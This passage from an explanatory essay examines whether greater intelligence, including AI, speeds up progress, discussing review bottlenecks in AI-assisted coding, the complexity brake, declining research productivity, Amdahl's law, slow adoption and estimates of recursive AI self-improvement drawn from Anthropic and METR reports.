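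This is the expert's queue from Garicano's model. The company dealt with it mainly by letting work bypass the human experts. Whether AI removed the limit or only hid it depends on how good the automated reviews were. The share of changes that engineers reversed did not rise, which is encouraging, but He and colleagues note that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

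The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active contributors rather than from how people generally treat AI-written code.

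In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers through to finished software. With all the types of AI tool studied, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the figure for commits includes the most autonomous agents and the figure for releases does not. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers did not estimate any effect on releases for the agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without these agents, commits rose by 140 per cent.

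Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, a stage's output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent, and multiplying X by ten raises it by 26 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would add no more than 26 per cent unless people put in more effort or AI took over some of their part.

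Some of that human effort goes into testing and polishing programs rather than coordination, and more capable AI may do much of this work for developers. Demirer, quoted by Eastwood, recommends smaller teams and more attention to the later stages. But finishing more software may not be enough either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. The apps may have been poor, or people may have had too little time to find them.

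### Organisations as superhuman intelligences

If organisations are already more intelligent than people, their history is evidence about what greater intelligence can do. The forum essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that they are. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, and points out that organisations pursue goals far more effectively than any individual could. They can also improve their own thinking by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research.

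Luke Muehlhauser, whom the author had interviewed, objected that organisations are less versatile than people. He also argued that organisations consist of human brains, each limited by the size of a skull, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The author replied that an organisation needs only the skills relevant to its goals, and that many organisations already own warehouses full of computers.

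The essay is right that organisations manage complexity no individual could. About 400,000 people worked on the programme that put astronauts on the Moon, and none of them understood every part of it. But organisations have been improving themselves for centuries without any one becoming intelligent enough to leave all the others behind. One commenter on the essay cited the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that profit per employee tends to fall as companies grow. Another replied that organisations "rule the world anyway", meaning that diminishing returns have not stopped them from transforming it.

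The record of organisations is a weaker guide to AI than the essay suggests, because many of their problems come from the people in them, who tire, leave and guard information. Some computer systems are much easier to expand. Another commenter describes databases that spread records across an enormous number of machines, with a directory for finding each record, so that the total work grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. This works when each request needs only a small part of the data, which is not true of every task an organisation faces.

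Conflicts between organisations are harder to blame on the limits of human brains. Governments and companies employ many of the most able people in the world, yet they still fight price wars, overfish the seas and build weapons that all of them would be safer without. Their experts often understand the danger well and have published detailed accounts of it. Each organisation continues because stopping alone would leave it worse off, and a more intelligent adviser might well recommend continuing.

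## Would greater intelligence speed up progress as a whole?

Hard computations, missing evidence and conflicts of interest hold back particular projects. Progress as a whole may also slow down because each discovery can make the next one harder. Whether greater intelligence could make up for this depends on how much of the work is thinking and whether people can reorganize the rest of it.

### The complexity brake

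In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten years later Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *MIT Technology Review* that science does not accelerate like this because of a "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. Their main example was the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which they say that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as we learn more. Extracts in *Existential risk from AI* show that they thought the same of nuclear fusion and cancer research.

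According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought the complexity brake would make all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they give no measures of progress, and that knowing only that progress is slow and much work remains isn't enough to tell whether human-level AI will arrive by then.

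Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, argued that there is less to understand about the brain than Allen and Greaves supposed. The brain's design is in the genome, and he estimated that the relevant part compresses to about 25 million bytes. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so most of them must come from repeated patterns or from experience. This is a good argument that the brain has a fairly short description, but a short description can still be very hard to understand.

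In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) made the more useful objection that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. AI developers have since done something similar by training language models on huge amounts of text without a detailed theory of the brain, and they still only partly understand how the models work. The complexity brake may well slow brain science, but it did not hold back AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

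### More researchers for each doubling

Economists have measured something close to the complexity brake. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. If raising crop yields by 2 per cent a year once took ten researchers and later takes forty, research productivity has fallen to a quarter.

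The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to grow at a steady pace.

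The fall depends partly on how progress is measured. Going from a million transistors to two million counts as the same progress as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than before. But percentages are the better measure for the argument about progress, because people usually care about how much faster or cheaper something becomes.

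A one-off increase in intelligence would offset a decline like this only temporarily. If it made researchers ten times as productive, it would make up for about 43 years of the decline at the present rate of growth. It would make up for fewer years if researchers used it to speed up growth, because they would use up the easier discoveries sooner.

Another economist, Benjamin Jones, attributes part of the problem to the "burden of knowledge". Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need to work in larger teams. In 2009 he reported that American inventors were producing their first inventions later, specialising more and working in larger teams. He also estimated that great scientists and inventors typically began making important contributions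 at about age 23 in 1900 and about age 31 in 2000.

An AI system avoids much of this burden because every copy of a trained model starts with what the model learned from the literature of every field. But the extra years of study can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. Someone who works from 31 to 65 instead of from 23 has a career about a fifth shorter, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Narrow specialisation may reduce productivity more, since a biologist may never hear of the statistical method that would solve her problem, while a mind that knew both fields would see the connection.

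Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, however intelligent they are. Greater intelligence helps if the remaining discoveries require more thought, but much less if they require larger experiments. For example, physicists found the electron with a glass tube on a bench, but needed a 27-kilometre collider to find the Higgs boson. Bloom and colleagues' figures combine both kinds of difficulty, so we can't use them to work out how much of the decline greater intelligence would reverse.

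### When thinking takes no time

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation does nothing for the rest. If a share f of a project becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 80 for thinking and 20 for laboratory work. Even if the thinking became instant, the project would still take 20 weeks, so faster thinking can make it at most five times as fast. The table shows how strongly the speedup depends on the share of the work that is thinking.

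| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is ten times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Nobody knows this share for science as a whole, and it is easy to misjudge because better thinking can also shorten laboratory work. Researchers spend much of that work on experiments that someone with better judgement would have skipped. Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining 20 weeks stay as they are. If a better plan needs only half the experiments, the project takes 10 weeks and runs ten times as fast.

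A better plan can greatly reduce the number of patients a clinical trial needs. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10 per cent to 8, as in the earlier example, takes about 3,200 patients in each group. If a more intelligent designer found a drug that reduced deaths to 2 per cent, about 140 in each group would be enough. Researchers would recruit them much sooner, but would still have to wait five years.

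People can also replace one input with another, for example by using computer simulations in place of some wind-tunnel tests. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at only 0.25 for software development. Suppose thinking and everything else count equally. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output 1.98 times, and no increase can more than double it. This is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises output about 30 times, and there is no ceiling. The long-run effect of greater intelligence therefore depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. The elasticity probably differs between mathematics, medicine and building railways.

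### Amodei's list and the reply from the chimpanzees

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five factors that limit the returns to intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data, which particle physicists lack despite their many ingenious theories
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems
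- constraints from people, including laws, habits and fears
- the laws of physics

Amodei still expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold acceleration is possible only if at least 90 per cent of the time now spent can be saved. He thought it could be, because intelligence would gradually find ways around most of the limits, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace some tests on people. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his list of limits is useful because the remedies differ. Better instruments provide data and better laws remove some human constraints, but the speed of light cannot be changed.

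A different reply comes from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning against building superintelligence. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* accepts that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but sees no reason to expect these near the human range. Human intelligence has many limitations too, and it still took people to the Moon and left chimpanzees far behind.

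The reply is right that knowing a limit exists doesn't tell us where it is. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the most useful possible level of intelligence. But the comparison with chimpanzees gives less reason to expect fast progress. People with roughly modern brains lived for some 300,000 years before anyone reached the Moon, and for most of that time they lacked accumulated knowledge, tools and large societies. Faster thinkers could accumulate knowledge faster, but bottlenecks such as the growth of a tree or a five-year trial would last just as long at any level of intelligence.

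### Why adoption takes time

An invention contributes little to progress until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption takes time, so the effects of AI will be gradual even if its capabilities improve quickly. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and users have to change how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, people have good reason to wait for evidence of safety.

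One historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor in each machine and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Better motors would not have produced the gains much sooner, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

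So far, surveys of ordinary companies fit this account. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Political resistance can also slow adoption. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

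Unlike electric motors, however, AI systems may be able to help users redesign their work. Some organisations also adopt AI very quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. The case for slow diffusion is therefore strongest for hospitals and governments, and weakest for companies that use AI to build AI.

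### Complexity that progress creates

Greater intelligence might also fail to keep up with complexity, because solving problems creates more of it. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding specialists, officials and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. Early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less. Rome, for example, paid for its early expansion with the treasure of the states it conquered. Later it had to defend long frontiers without new treasure, and emperors reduced the silver in the coins that paid the army. A society in this position can become vulnerable to shocks it would once have survived.

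Tainter compares the resources a society uses to maintain complexity with the benefits it gets in return. Greater intelligence could reduce those resources or increase the benefits. For example, more intelligent people could run a tax system more easily, or design a simpler one that raises as much money. Diminishing returns also do not always end in collapse. Tainter recognised that new sources of energy can support more complexity, and industrial societies have been growing more complex for two centuries.

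In modern medicine, every useful new drug adds possible interactions with all the old ones. Ten drugs can be combined in 45 pairs, and 1,000 drugs in 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A computer can instantly check a prescription against the known interactions, so doctors don't have to remember them. But researchers still need evidence from patients to discover interactions, and they can never test every combination.

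Ordinary people must handle much of this added complexity. A slide in Gottfredson's *The Rising Complexity of Everyday Life* (2012) is headed "Innovation increases complexity". In her account, the job of managing a chronic illness changes whenever a doctor orders a new treatment. She also reports a test in which patients at urban hospitals examined real medicine labels and documents. Among those with very low health literacy, 70 per cent did not know how many pills to take, compared with 13 per cent of those with adequate literacy. Even among patients with adequate literacy, 22 per cent could not understand a consent form.

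Gottfredson adds that rising complexity favours the young, because the ability to learn and reason peaks in early adulthood, while chronic illness becomes more common with age. A medical advance can therefore help the average patient and still be too complex for many of the people who need it most.

Progress doesn't have to leave users with harder tasks. An insulin pump that measures blood glucose and adjusts the dose does much of the calculation that patients once did themselves, although engineers had to manage more complexity to make this possible. Gottfredson likewise recommends that health workers concentrate on the critical tasks, teach them efficiently and give more support to people who need it. Whether tasks become easier depends a lot on whether designers want to simplify them. A telephone company that profits from confusing tariffs could use a more intelligent adviser to make them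 more confusing, and customers would then need better advisers just to find the cheapest tariff.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Greater machine intelligence should speed up AI research before most other fields, because developers can use a new model in their own work as soon as they have trained it. If better models speed up the research that produces them, each improvement could help bring the next one sooner. But this feedback alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computing power, energy, data, experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns among the possible limits. In Naam's calculation, the gains shrink even though each model designs a better one.

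Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capabilities improve faster and faster without more outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. One point on this scale is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

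Suppose a new model scores one point higher on the index and raises research effort by 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that in the long run this improves algorithms by about the same percentage, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each been roughly tripling every year. They also estimate that each unit of improvement in algorithms, measured on a natural logarithmic scale, raises the index by about 6.5 points. The extra research therefore adds about 6.5 × 0.15, or one more point, so each round of feedback is as strong as the last. If each point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent, progress accelerates, and if the increase is smaller, the feedback weakens with each round.

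Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the benefit per point to be rising.

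The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a figure of ten times. If that figure is right and research effort grows at the same rate as before, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year but research effort has been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the original threshold doubles to about 31 per cent. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than it was. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which companies can spend on more chips.

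According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic has also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because Anthropic used Claude to assess Claude's work, it may have missed mistakes that the models share.

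The pace of research has changed much less than the index. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but does not yet believe that AI has doubled the pace. These findings are compatible, because even if the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer now merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become a constraint. If the overall pace has less than doubled, the gain is less than about 4.5 per cent per point over the same 16 points, which is below both 7 and 15 per cent.

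These estimates still rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that staff struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. METR also warns that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so the lack of full automation is only limited reassurance.

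AI may also be making the easier improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but so far takes only the low-hanging ones. Agents may reach higher branches if they keep improving, but otherwise their contribution will slow as the easy improvements run out. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, however intelligent the programmer is. Both effects could produce a burst of rapid progress that soon ends.

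A burst could also start unnoticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how the feedback competes with the rising difficulty of research, and finds that progress can become self-amplifying before it looks any faster. Conversely, extra funding can produce rapid progress without self-amplification. When laboratories share improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single laboratory is, so figures from one company may understate the effect.

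In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15 per cent threshold say they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability improves productivity. A laboratory could give a new model to some of its research teams, leave the others with the previous one, and compare how much the two groups achieve.
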